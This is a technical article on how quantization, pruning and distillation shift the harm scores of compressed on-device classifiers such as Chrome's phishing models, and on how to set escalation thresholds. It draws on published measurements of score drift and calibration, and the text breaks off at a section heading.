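# Calibrating the scores of compressed on-device classifiers and setting escalation thresholds

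## What an on-device classifier's score is used for

An on-device classifier is a small machine-learning model that runs on a phone or in a browser and sorts content without first sending it to a server. Providers use these models to find phishing pages (imitations of a bank's or shop's site that collect passwords), scam messages and other harmful material. The model gives each item a harm score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. Items that score at or above an escalation threshold set by the provider go to a larger model on the provider's servers, or to a human reviewer, for a second judgement. Items below the threshold pass and normally get no further review.

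Providers usually compress on-device classifiers to make them small and fast enough for the device, and compression can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. If the threshold is 0.5, an item that the original model scored at 0.52 may get 0.48 from the compressed one, and the device then won't send it to the server.

### How a page moves through Chrome

Google's Chrome browser is a convenient example because most of its code is public through the open-source Chromium project. Chrome first checks a page's address against Google's lists of known dangerous sites. According to Chromium's *Safe Browsing*, an older design document, the on-device model is meant to catch phishing pages not yet on those lists.

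The browser then determines whether to run the model. The detection code in Chromium (2020) skips incognito tabs, pages on private network addresses and sites that an employer's policy has approved. Some events trigger a separate check, such as when a page requests a keyboard lock, fills the screen or shows a credit-card form.

In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues examined Chrome's scoring stage to test whether phishing pages could evade it, and found two classifiers. The older one is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature it finds in the page's address, HTML structure and wording. If the score exceeds 0.5, Chrome reports the page to Google. The newer one classifies a screenshot of the page, which Chrome shrinks to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges to 224 by 224 and passes to a 3.05 MB neural network with 55 hidden layers. The network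 returns 19 numbers, one for "benign" and 18 for types of phishing, and each of the 18 has its own threshold. Google has hashed the labels, but Miao and colleagues infer from the outputs that the types may correspond to often-imitated brands such as Amazon and Netflix.

Contrary to their diagram, the image model does not block pages by itself, at least in the system as it stood two years later. Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025), in *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, asked Chromium's developers whether a page counts as phishing once any visual score crosses its threshold. Daniel Rubery, answering for the project, said that it does not. When a score crosses its threshold, Chrome sends some data about the page to Safe Browsing, Google's server-side service, which runs a heavier classification. Chrome warns the user only if Safe Browsing also classifies the page as phishing. The text-based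 model works the same way.

### Why the small model decides so little

Rubery explained that Google designs the on-device models to use little compute and to have high recall, meaning they catch most of the harmful pages. But Google wants its warnings to have high precision, meaning most of the pages that get one are harmful. Few small models have both high recall and high precision when harmful pages are rare.

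Suppose, for illustration, that a million page visits include 100 to phishing pages, and the on-device model flags 95 of those along with 0.1% of the harmless visits. About 1,000 of the 1,095 flagged pages are then harmless. If each flag triggered a warning, more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to click past them. The model is still very good as a filter, because the server has to examine only about 1,095 pages instead of a million. The escalation rate, the share of all items sent to the server, is about 0.11%. The miss rate, the share of harmful items that score below the threshold, is 5%. The server model can clear the 1,000 false alarms but can't catch the five missed pages, because it never receives them.

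The most obvious reason for this arrangement is cost. According to a comment in the feature list in Chromium (2017), the on-device models run on "a large fraction of navigations", and checking all of those on a server would be expensive. Processing time and battery power are also limited on the device. Google reported on the Chromium Blog that it had made its image-based phishing check 50 times faster and reduced its battery use.

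The threshold affects users' privacy as well as their safety. The same post stated that Safe Browsing's default mode never sent images outside the browser. Google's help page *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* says that under standard protection, Chrome may send a page's full address and bits of its content when the page fails the phishing check. Users who opt in to Enhanced Protection share addresses and samples of page content more freely. For standard users, a lower threshold means that the addresses of more harmless pages go to Google.

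Phishing sites need to be detected quickly because they are short-lived. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) report in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so Google's crawlers have little chance of finding it before users do. They also report that some sites show crawlers a different page from the one they show people. A model in the browser examines the page the user sees.

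### What Chrome does now

Bawa and colleagues introduced another on-device model, which arrived with Chrome 137 in May 2025. When a page did something typical of tech-support scams, such as locking the keyboard, Chrome used Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, to extract signals from the page's contents, such as its purpose. For users with Enhanced Protection, Chrome sent these signals to Safe Browsing, where they were combined with other information about the site to produce the verdict. Gemini Nano was much larger than the phishing classifiers but, like them, could not block a page.

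Google has since moved this step off the device. Pogorelec (2026) reported in October, in *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes*, that a Gemini model on Google's servers now does the analysis for Enhanced Protection users, and that Safe Browsing still gives the final verdict. Chrome still starts with a check that needs less compute, and sends the page's text to the model only when that check finds high-confidence scam indicators.

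The same update split Chrome's site warnings into two tiers, where a tier is a range of scores or verdicts that get the same treatment. "Dangerous" sites keep the full-page red warning. "Suspicious" sites, where Google is less sure, get a milder one, which lets Google act on evidence too weak to justify a red screen. Rijo (2026) notes in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that Google did not publish the thresholds between the tiers.

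It is harder to establish how much the small phishing classifiers still do for users on standard protection. As of August 2026, Chromium's feature list had a switch for ending page-load checks for those users and another for sending Android scam checks to a server model, with a daily cap on scans. A switch can be declared without being turned on, so the code is not enough to tell how much the classifiers are still used.

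### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision. Miao and colleagues found that Chrome's image classifier uses 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cuts its size by 75%. A real value R becomes an integer Q by the rule Q = round(R/S + Z), where the scale S is the size of one step and the zero point Z is the integer that represents zero. The software recovers an approximation of R by computing (Q − Z) × S. In one of their examples, R is 2.365, S is 0.4057 and Z is 131, so R/S + Z is 136.83, which rounds to 137. Converting 137 back gives 2.434. The difference of about 0.07 is rounding error, and every layer adds some. The final output is an integer from 0 to 255, divided by 256, so this model can produce only 256 different scores. Engineers often choose S and Z by running sample inputs through the network and recording the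 range of values. These samples are quantizer-tuning data, which many software tools call "calibration data" even though they have nothing to do with whether the model's probabilities are right.

Pruning removes parts of a network that appear to contribute little. The simplest method sets the weights nearest to zero to exactly zero. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or channels, which speeds up the network more on ordinary hardware. Engineers usually train the pruned network further to recover some of the lost accuracy.

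Distillation trains a new, smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher gives a phishing page a score of 0.7, the student's target is 0.7, whereas a human label would be 1. The student therefore learns to score pages as the teacher does, and if the teacher's probabilities are too high, the student's tend to be too high as well.

### Ranking and calibration

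In a comment in Chromium's scoring code (2011), the developers describe the score as the probability that a page with the given features is phishing. A filter does not strictly need this, because a score can rank pages correctly without being an accurate probability.

Ranking concerns the order: does a harmful item outscore a harmless one? The usual measure is the share of all harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful item has the higher score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of the items scored 0.8, about 80% are harmful. Here are five invented pages:

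| Page | Harmful? | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bank login | yes | 0.09 |
| Fake parcel-fee form | yes | 0.08 |
| Real bank login | no | 0.03 |
| Online shop | no | 0.02 |
| Recipe blog | no | 0.01 |

The model scores the harmful page higher in all six harmful–harmless pairs, so its ranking is perfect, but its calibration is very poor. The average score is 0.046, which implies that fewer than one page in twenty is harmful, when two of the five are. With only five pages this gap could be chance, but chance would not explain it if each row stood for a thousand similar pages. With a threshold of 0.5 both phishing pages pass, while with a threshold of 0.05 the model makes no mistakes.

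Conversely, a model that gave all five pages a score of 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since 40% of the pages are harmful, but it would be useless for deciding which ones to send on.

Compression can damage either property, and one can change without the other. A classifier's logit is its raw output before conversion to a probability. For two classes, the logit z is the log of the odds, and the harm score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a change to the model halves every logit. The pages stay in the same order, so ranking is unaffected. But a page that scored 0.9 had odds of 9 to 1, and halving the logit takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. If the threshold is 0.8, the server no longer receives that page. If the threshold is 0.5, the server receives the same pages as before, because a score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, which halving leaves unchanged.

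The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts labelled items into groups with similar scores, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share of items that turned out harmful, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For 1,000 invented pages:

| Score range | Pages | Average score | Harmful pages | Harmful share | Gap | Gap × share of pages |
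|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 800 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.012 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.061, but scores just above a threshold of 0.5 are off by 0.25. Low-scoring pages dominate the average, and real browsing includes far more of them. Adding 99,000 harmless pages with a score of zero would lower the ECE to about 0.0006 without changing the errors above the threshold. The choice of groups also affects the ECE. For escalation, a low ECE is weak evidence that the scores are reliable unless the scores around the threshold are also checked.

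### Harm score and confidence

Much of the research on passing items from small models to large ones uses the model's confidence instead of a harm score. Confidence is the probability the model gives its own top answer. With two classes, a page with a harm score of 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, because the top answer is "harmless". Many cascades (chains of models in which a small one runs first) escalate when confidence is low. Suppose three pages have harm scores of 0.03, 0.55 and 0.98. A cascade that escalates whenever confidence is below 0.9 sends on only the middle page and accepts the small model's answer on the other two. A system like Chrome's, with a harm-score threshold of 0.5, sends on the last two, including the page at 0.98, which is the most important one for the server to check.

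The difference between confidence and harm score also matters for calibration, because many papers compute ECE by comparing confidence with the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 pages a harm score of 0.9, and 80 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 pages a score of 0.1, and none are harmful. Its confidence is 0.9 on all 200 pages and it is right on 180, or 90%, so its ECE on confidence is zero. Its ECE on the harm score is 0.1, because the scores are 0.1 too high in both groups. A published ECE may therefore say little about how far to trust a harm-score threshold.

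With more than two classes, a classifier's top answer can be "benign" even when it puts most of the probability on phishing. A model like Chrome's image classifier might give a page 0.4 for "benign" and 0.3 for each of two kinds of phishing, for a phishing total of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 on each phishing output would let that page through.

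## How quantization changes scores near a threshold

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which shifts the logit and changes the harm score. The change in an item's score is its score drift. Whether drift moves an item across the threshold depends on the item's margin, the distance between its score before quantization and the threshold. The item that fell from 0.52 to 0.48 in the earlier example crossed the threshold of 0.5 because it had a margin of 0.02 and a drift of −0.04. The same drift would leave an item at 0.9 well above the threshold.

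### From rounded weights to a changed decision

The *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* covers LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices. It uses the formula already given for Chrome's image classifier: real value = (integer − zero point) × scale. For weights, the zero point is always 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127, so each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of the scale. A common choice of scale is the largest weight divided by the largest integer. With 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so the scale is about 18 times as large.

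This example uses an invented model with three features, a constant term of −1.9 and a threshold of 0.5. The largest weight is 1.27, so the scale is 0.01 at 8 bits and 0.181 at 4 bits. LiteRT stores constant terms in 32 bits, so their rounding error is negligible.

| | Feature value | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 2 | 0.624 | 0.62 | 0.544 |
| Weight 2 | 1 | −0.466 | −0.47 | −0.544 |
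| Weight 3 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Logit | | 0.152 | 0.140 | −0.086 |
| Harm score | | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.479 |

The 8-bit model still sends this page to the server, but the 4-bit model lets it pass. Both rounding errors happened to lower the logit in this example. In a network with millions of weights, many rounding errors cancel. But each layer also receives slightly wrong outputs from the layer before it, and a fully 8-bit network rounds those outputs too.

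*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's top choice is guaranteed to stay the same after quantization only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds twice the largest rounding error, because the leader's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. A threshold is fixed, so a single harm score only needs to be farther from it than the largest rounding error.

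Zhou and colleagues also explain why classifiers tolerate rounding well. Training compares the correct class with every other class, which encourages a wide gap between their scores. Search models have narrower gaps, and models that kept their classification accuracy after quantization still changed 14% to 46% of their top search results. Decisions at a low escalation threshold may be less protected from rounding than ordinary classifications, because training pushes scores away from 0.5, where "harmful" and "harmless" tie, but does not specifically push them away from 0.01.

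### Only 256 possible scores

LiteRT's specification fixes the output scale at 1/256 for any model that converts logits to probabilities in 8 bits, so every score is a multiple of 1/256. This is why Chrome's image classifier can produce only 256 different scores.

A threshold of 0.01 falls between the scores 2/256 (0.0078) and 3/256 (0.0117), so an item needs a score of at least 3/256 to reach the server. Thresholds of 0.008 and 0.0115 would select the same items. To send slightly more, a provider has to lower the threshold to 2/256, which adds every item with that score. If 3,000 of a million pages score 3/256 or more and another 4,000 score 2/256, the escalation rate jumps from 0.3% to 0.7%, and no rate in between is possible. Scores below about 0.002 round to zero, so a page with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful gets the same score as one with a one-in-a-million chance.

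In the middle of the score range, the logit limits precision more than the output does, because the logit is also an 8-bit integer. If the logits run from −12 to 12, one step is 0.094. Near a score of 0.5, that step changes the score by about 0.024, or six output levels, so most of the levels there never occur. At a score of 0.01, the same step changes the score by only 0.0009. A provider with a threshold of 0.01 could therefore get steps about four times finer by comparing the logit with −4.6 before converting it to a probability.

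Google also warns that different hardware may deviate slightly from the specification, so results may not match bit for bit. A page whose score is near a rounding boundary could be sent to the server by one phone but pass on another.

### Drift and flips in speaker verification

Some of the most detailed measurements of drift come from speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings are of the same person. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (Leguillier, Matrouf and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that converts each recording into a list of numbers and scores the pair by how similar the two lists are. The system accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. Phishing detection likewise compares one score with one threshold.

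They used two networks, ResNet-36 and the much deeper ResNet-200, and compressed the weights of each to 4, 3 and 2 bits. Each layer had its own set of 16, 8 or 4 allowed values rather than evenly spaced steps. They then trained the networks for another 40 passes over the data with the rounding in place, which is called quantization-aware training. The drift they measured is therefore what remained after the networks had adapted to rounding.

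Quantization appears to reduce overall accuracy only slightly. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. On test sets similar to the training data, ResNet-36's equal error rate rose from 1.23% at full precision to 1.28% at 4 bits, 1.30% at 3 bits and 1.46% at 2 bits. ResNet-200's rose from 0.98% at full precision to 1.13% at 2 bits.

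Leguillier and colleagues then sorted pairs by their original margin and counted "harmful flips", which are correct decisions that became wrong. "Harmful" here refers to the error, not to the content. The drift figures below are averages over three test sets, and the flip rates come from the hardest one.

| Network | Bits | Mean absolute drift | Harmful flips, margin under 0.01 | Margin 0.05 to 0.1 | Margin over 0.1 |
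|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-36 | 4 | 0.0147 | 0.2043 | 0.0014 | 0.000002 |
| ResNet-36 | 3 | 0.0175 | 0.2138 | 0.0037 | 0.000006 |
| ResNet-36 | 2 | 0.0301 | 0.2389 | 0.0335 | 0.00016 |
| ResNet-200 | 4 | 0.0198 | 0.2181 | 0.0093 | 0.00001 |
| ResNet-200 | 3 | 0.0214 | 0.2115 | 0.0137 | 0.00002 |
| ResNet-200 | 2 | 0.0257 | 0.2204 | 0.0241 | 0.00006 |

Lower precision mainly widens the band of items around the threshold whose decisions are at risk of flipping. Going from 4 bits to 2 hardly changes the flip rate closest to the threshold, where even a small drift can flip a decision, but it greatly increases the rate further out. For ResNet-36, flips become 24 times as common at margins of 0.05 to 0.1, and 80 times as common beyond 0.1.

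In ResNet-36 at 2 bits, the drift also lowered the scores of same-speaker pairs and raised those of different-speaker pairs, so the two groups overlapped more. If a harm classifier behaved this way, harmful items would score lower and harmless ones higher. The provider would get more misses and more false alarms, and moving the threshold could reduce one only by increasing the other.

Unfamiliar data increased the drift. On two test sets unlike the training data, ResNet-36's mean drift was 0.0228 at 4 bits and 0.0372 at 2 bits. A provider that measures drift only on familiar data would probably underestimate it.

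### Treating drift as random noise

A rough calculation shows how well the average drift predicts flips. Suppose drift has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean absolute drift is then about 0.8σ, so ResNet-36's σ is about 0.018 at 4 bits (0.0147/0.8) and 0.038 at 2 bits. An item with margin m flips if its score drifts towards the threshold by more than m. The probability of this is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

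For margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, this gives a flip rate of 39% at 4 bits and 45% at 2 bits. A flip is harmful only if it turns a right decision into a wrong one. In this narrow band, the items just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same mix of items that should be accepted and items that should be rejected. The system accepts one side and rejects the other, so about half of its decisions are right before quantization. Halving the flip rates gives the predictions in the first two rows below. Farther from the threshold, most decisions start out right, so the total flip rate serves as an upper limit on the harmful flip rate.

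| Margin | Bits | Predicted harmful flips | Reported harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01 | 4 | about 0.20 | 0.204 |
| Under 0.01 | 2 | about 0.22 | 0.239 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 4 | at most 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2 | at most 0.032 | 0.0335 |

The estimate is good near the threshold but poor in the tail at 4 bits, where the reported rate is at least three times the prediction. It fails completely for scores more than 0.1 from the threshold. The 4-bit prediction at 0.1 is about 0.03 flips per million, but the reported average beyond that distance is 2 per million. Some items evidently drift much further than a Gaussian with this average drift would predict. Flips this far from the threshold are the worst for a filter, because they include items that the original model scored as clearly harmful.

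Assuming a mean of zero also hides any systematic drift. At 2 bits, a harmful item with a margin of 0.05 has a 9% chance of falling below the threshold under zero-mean noise. If the scores of harmful items also drop by 0.01 on average, the chance is 14%.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a systematic shift of this kind in a small model that chooses between options. It defines the margin as the log-probability of the original top option minus that of the most likely other option. Rounding barely changed the scale of the margins but subtracted a roughly constant amount from them, 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. A straight line with this offset predicted the share of unseen items that flipped to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. It was much less accurate for individual items, explaining only 39% of the variation in their margins at 3 bits.

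The Gaussian estimate can also be too high. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applies it to reward models, which score the answers of language models. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89% to 100% of flips were at margins of less than two standard deviations of the drift. The estimate was too high for reward models that output a single number, but too low in two of six settings for language models acting as judges. The worst was Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, where the estimate was 23.6% and the observed flip rate was 37.6%, because decisions still flipped at margins of three to five standard deviations. A provider can use the estimate as a first guess, but would have to run the original and quantized models on the same items to learn whether it is too high or too low.

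### How confident decisions fare

Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) had already found that flips concentrate among uncertain items. In *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*, they reduced the weights of image classifiers from 8 bits to 4, and low-confidence answers changed first. Many of those answers were already wrong, so changing them reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers argue that overconfidence can help a model keep its accuracy because fewer of its correct answers are close to a tie, so better-calibrated models may lose more accuracy when quantized.

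This is also why accuracy is a poor measure of flips. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions but changed its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because nearly equal numbers of decisions went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For a filter, these changes do not fully cancel out, because a newly missed phishing page can harm someone who isn't helped by a newly caught page elsewhere.

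Confident flips were rare in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026). In one of its two decision models, the reference version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 98% to 100% of the flips at 8 bits and 86% to 90% at 4 bits. One 4-bit version changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the reference version had been at least 90% confident, or about 0.06%. A service that scores billions of pages would still see many such cases.

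The 8-bit versions did well in that comparison, but 8-bit rounding can make a model's answers depend on how its inputs are batched or padded. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested LLM.int8(), a widely used method that rounds a network's intermediate values as well as its weights. Changing which items shared a batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers of six models, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. Padding an input with blanks changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the answers in three of the models. Rounding the intermediate values turned tiny numerical differences into different answers, a problem that a 4-bit format that rounds only the weights did not have. LiteRT works differently from LLM.int8(), but it also rounds intermediate values, so a provider would do better to measure drift on the phone itself,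 one page at a time, than in large batches on a server.

### Re-scoring only the ambiguous items

Because flips cluster around the threshold, Leguillier and colleagues built a cascade that uses higher precision only for scores near it. A 2-bit copy of ResNet-36 first scores every pair, and a mapping fitted on separate data converts the score to the full-precision scale. If the converted score is far enough from the threshold, the cascade uses it to decide. Otherwise a 3-bit copy scores the pair, and if that result is also too close to the threshold, a 4-bit copy decides.

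On the hardest of the familiar test sets, 78% of pairs stopped at 2 bits, 11% stopped at 3 and 11% went on to 4. The equal error rate averaged 3.95% over all five test sets, compared with 3.91% at full precision and 4.29% with the 2-bit model alone.

The cascade recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the 4-bit model alone also scored 3.95%. The cascade's advantage is in average computation. Leguillier and colleagues count computation as the sum of the bit widths of the models a pair passes through, so a pair that needs all three counts as 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The average was 3.12 on the hardest familiar test set, less than the 4 of a single 4-bit pass. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese-language collection, so many pairs were ambiguous that the average reached 4.30, more than if the 4-bit model had been run on every pair. The cascade also has to keep three models in memory, which takes 34.8 MB, compared with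 13.5 MB for the 4-bit model.

A phone with a harm-score threshold could use a simpler version. Items just above the threshold go to the server anyway, so to reduce misses the phone needs to re-score only those just below it. It could also send that band straight to the server, at the price of a higher escalation rate. (The section on conformal prediction covers a test for whether a quantized answer has changed.)

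### Conflicting evidence on calibration

Quantization can leave a model's decisions unchanged while making its scores more or less accurate as probabilities. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises an early study by Proskurina and colleagues, who found in 2024 that 4-bit quantization raised the calibration error of language models and lowered their confidence in correct answers. The effect was largest on questions where a model was already unsure.

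Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, report a much larger effect. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to two small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and simulated the simplest kind of rounding.

| Model | Bits | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 0.676 | 0.494 | 0.182 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 |
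| 0.6B | 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 0.240 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.240 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 0.902 | 0.618 | 0.284 |

In every row, the ECE equals confidence minus accuracy. The models were already overconfident before quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits the models became less accurate while staying almost as confident.

By contrast, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, found that quantization often improved the calibration of vision-language models such as CLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written labels. Of 20,160 test runs at 8 bits, nearly 40% had a lower ECE than the original model, and 8.5% improved on both ECE and accuracy. Models pretrained on curated collections of images and captions often became better calibrated, while for models pretrained on LAION, a noisy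 collection from the web, the ECE rose by 49% on average.

The two studies disagree partly because they differ in bit width. Khan and colleagues also found almost no change at 8 bits. The quantization method also matters. Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization without retraining generally worsened calibration, especially when it covered the part of the model that processes the labels. Methods that retrained the model with rounding in place lowered the ECE by 5% on average.

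Bouguerra and colleagues propose that the gains occur because rounding error masks the weakest components of a model's internal features, so the model relies on coarser, more robust ones. Their measurements do show that the weak components lose the most signal. They also say the noise reduces overconfidence in models trained on curated data, but this is hard to reconcile with their plots, which show that those models are underconfident before quantization.

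A simpler explanation may be that quantization lowers accuracy but leaves confidence alone, so its effect on calibration depends on whether the model started out underconfident or overconfident. Suppose an underconfident model has a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.66. If quantization lowers accuracy by three points, the gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. For an overconfident model with the same confidence and an accuracy of 0.54, the same loss would widen the gap from 0.06 to 0.09. This fits the results for the Qwen3 models, which were overconfident, and for the vision models, since those trained on LAION started out overconfident. It can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also improved in some runs. Still, a lower ECE after quantization doesn't prove that the model is better.

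Some of the reported changes may be little more than noise or a shift towards one answer. Abbas and colleagues compared eight language models with fewer than two billion parameters on five datasets, at 8 and 4 bits. Only 11 of the 80 changes in ECE were statistically distinguishable from zero, and about 4 would be expected by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements. The largest increase, 0.154, came from a model that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on a set of yes-or-no questions. After 4-bit quantization, its share of "yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, although "yes" was correct 62% of the time. When they added one constant to all its logits to undo this shift, the increase became a decrease of 0.031.

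A preference for certain answers may also have inflated Khan and colleagues' result. Their questions had options labelled A to D, and at 4 bits the smaller model chose A 78% of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. A harm classifier has no lettered options, but it could easily develop a similar bias toward yes or no. If quantization lowers every logit by 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores selects only the items that the original model scored at 0.62 or more. The ranking stays the same, but the miss rate goes up. Refitting the probabilities, which a later section covers, can correct a uniform shift like this one.

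The closest evidence to harm scoring comes from *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), which included a dataset of toxic comments among its five tasks. Across five language models at 4 and 8 bits, Singh and Sajjad judged the effect on calibration to be generally minor, with no consistent direction. However, Llama-2-7B at 4 bits lost 14% of its accuracy and 13% of its confidence on the toxic comments. These models are about a thousand times the size of Chrome's image classifier. All of these studies also measured the calibration of the model's answers, averaged over all items. None reports how well a harm score matches the frequency of harm near a low threshold, which a provider would need to know.

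### Choosing the quantizer-tuning data

Providers can influence drift through the examples they use to tune the quantizer. GPTQ, a common method for language models, runs sample text through the network and rounds each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs on those samples change as little as possible. The samples are often ordinary prose, such as Wikipedia articles, which contain few of the borderline cases whose classification is most likely to change.

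Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, selected calibration samples for which the original model's decision was close. They scored the model's doubt about each candidate as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options, then mixed the highest-scoring examples with generic text. The method leaves the quantizer unchanged, and the finished model takes no longer to run.

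In one test, models read a passage and decided whether it contained the answer to a question, a two-way decision like harmful or harmless. At 4 bits, models tuned on Wikipedia text agreed with their originals on 74% of decisions. With a set of 128 samples, three quarters of them doubtful, agreement rose to 85%. The share of questions that the models judged answerable also stayed closer to the original share, with the average deviation falling from 0.23 to 0.10. This share corresponds to the escalation rate in a filter.

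The generic text was still necessary, since agreement was only 81% with doubtful examples alone. The best mixture also depended on the task. On six broader sets of multiple-choice questions, the three-quarters mixture did worse than random examples from similar tasks. Yang and colleagues argue that no ratio can suit every purpose. If a share θ of the cases that matter are borderline, and a share r of the tuning examples are, then the error on the cases that matter can differ from the error on the tuning examples by up to |θ − r|. That limit is smallest when r equals θ, and θ varies with the use. They present this as a guide to design, and it does not predict the best ratio for a particular quantizer.

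The method preserves the original model's decisions but does not necessarily make its probabilities accurate. ECE was worse than the original model's in 62.5% of the combinations of model and dataset with the three-quarters mixture, and in 58.3% with Wikipedia text. For an escalation threshold of 0.01, the selection rule would also need to change, because it favours examples whose two options are nearly tied, at a score of about 0.5, and would pick few of the pages that the original model scored near 0.01.

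## How pruning and distillation change scores

Pruning and distillation can shift a classifier's scores more, and less evenly, than rounding, which changes each weight only slightly. The training involved in both methods can correct the scores or distort them further.

### Removing weights, channels and layers

The three-feature model from the previous section gave its example page a harm score of 0.538. The model's weight closest to zero is −0.466, so pruning by magnitude would remove it first. Removing it would raise the page's logit from 0.152 to 0.618 and its score to 0.65. Rounding to 4 bits changed the same weight by only 0.078.

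The drift also depends on the page's value for the second feature. A page with a value of 0 keeps its score, while the score of a page with a value of 2 drifts twice as far. The feature's negative weight made it a sign that a page was genuine, so removing it sends more genuine pages to the server. If the smallest weight had been positive, pruning would have lowered the scores of harmful pages instead.

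In a large network, thousands of weights affect the logit, and many of the errors from removing individual weights cancel, as rounding errors do. But removing a channel from an image classifier removes a map of where some pattern occurs in the picture, along with every weight applied to that map. If the pattern is a padlock icon, the logits of all pages with padlocks shift in the same direction, while those of other pages barely change.

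Removing a whole layer affects every input. In many networks, each layer adds an update to a running total, so without one layer, the later layers receive totals unlike those they received in training. Engineers typically remove the layers that change the total least, as measured by the cosine similarity between the total before and after the layer (1 means the two point in the same direction). They average this similarity over sample inputs, so a layer that barely changes the total on typical text could still matter for a rare kind of scam.

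SparseGPT, a pruning method for language models, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, while a simpler method called Wanda leaves them unchanged. This adjustment makes SparseGPT more sensitive to the sample inputs that guide it. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that when both methods removed 60% of a Llama model's weights, the benchmark result ranged from 40 to 59 points with SparseGPT, depending on the samples, but only from 34 to 38 with Wanda. "Calibration" in that title refers to the samples, not to the accuracy of probabilities.

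### Image classifiers that stayed calibrated

The most favourable evidence on pruning comes from image classifiers. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They pruned the trained networks by 10% to 70%, then trained them for another 40 passes over the data.

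Removing single weights gave a lower ECE than the original network's at every pruning ratio up to 70%. Removing whole filters, which produce the channels, did not raise the ECE above the original's at ratios up to 50%. The same was true of a method that selects channels during training, up to 40% in one network and 50% in another. Beyond those ratios, the ECE rose slightly.

The filter ratios make the pruning sound more drastic than it was, because Mitra and colleagues pruned filters only in the first layer and the last six of 13 in one network, and only in part of the first of three stages in the other. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra training, which the unpruned networks apparently did not get.

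Unfamiliar data harmed calibration far more than pruning did. When Mitra and colleagues added noise, blur or simulated weather to the photographs, the ECE at the highest severity was more than 400% higher than on clean images. The pruned networks did no worse than the originals.

Removing weights can help partly because large networks memorise their training labels, including the wrong ones, and become overconfident. In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) scrambled some of the training labels and removed 20% of the weights at a time. Pruning one network from 10.5 million weights to about 50,000 reduced its error rate from 14.6% to 12.8%. On artificial data, where the true probability of each label could be calculated, the pruned networks estimated it more accurately than the full ones, which were strongly overconfident. However, Arora and colleagues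 chose the best pruned network by its test error, which makes pruning look somewhat better than it is, and they scrambled the labels deliberately.

### Language models with fewer attention layers

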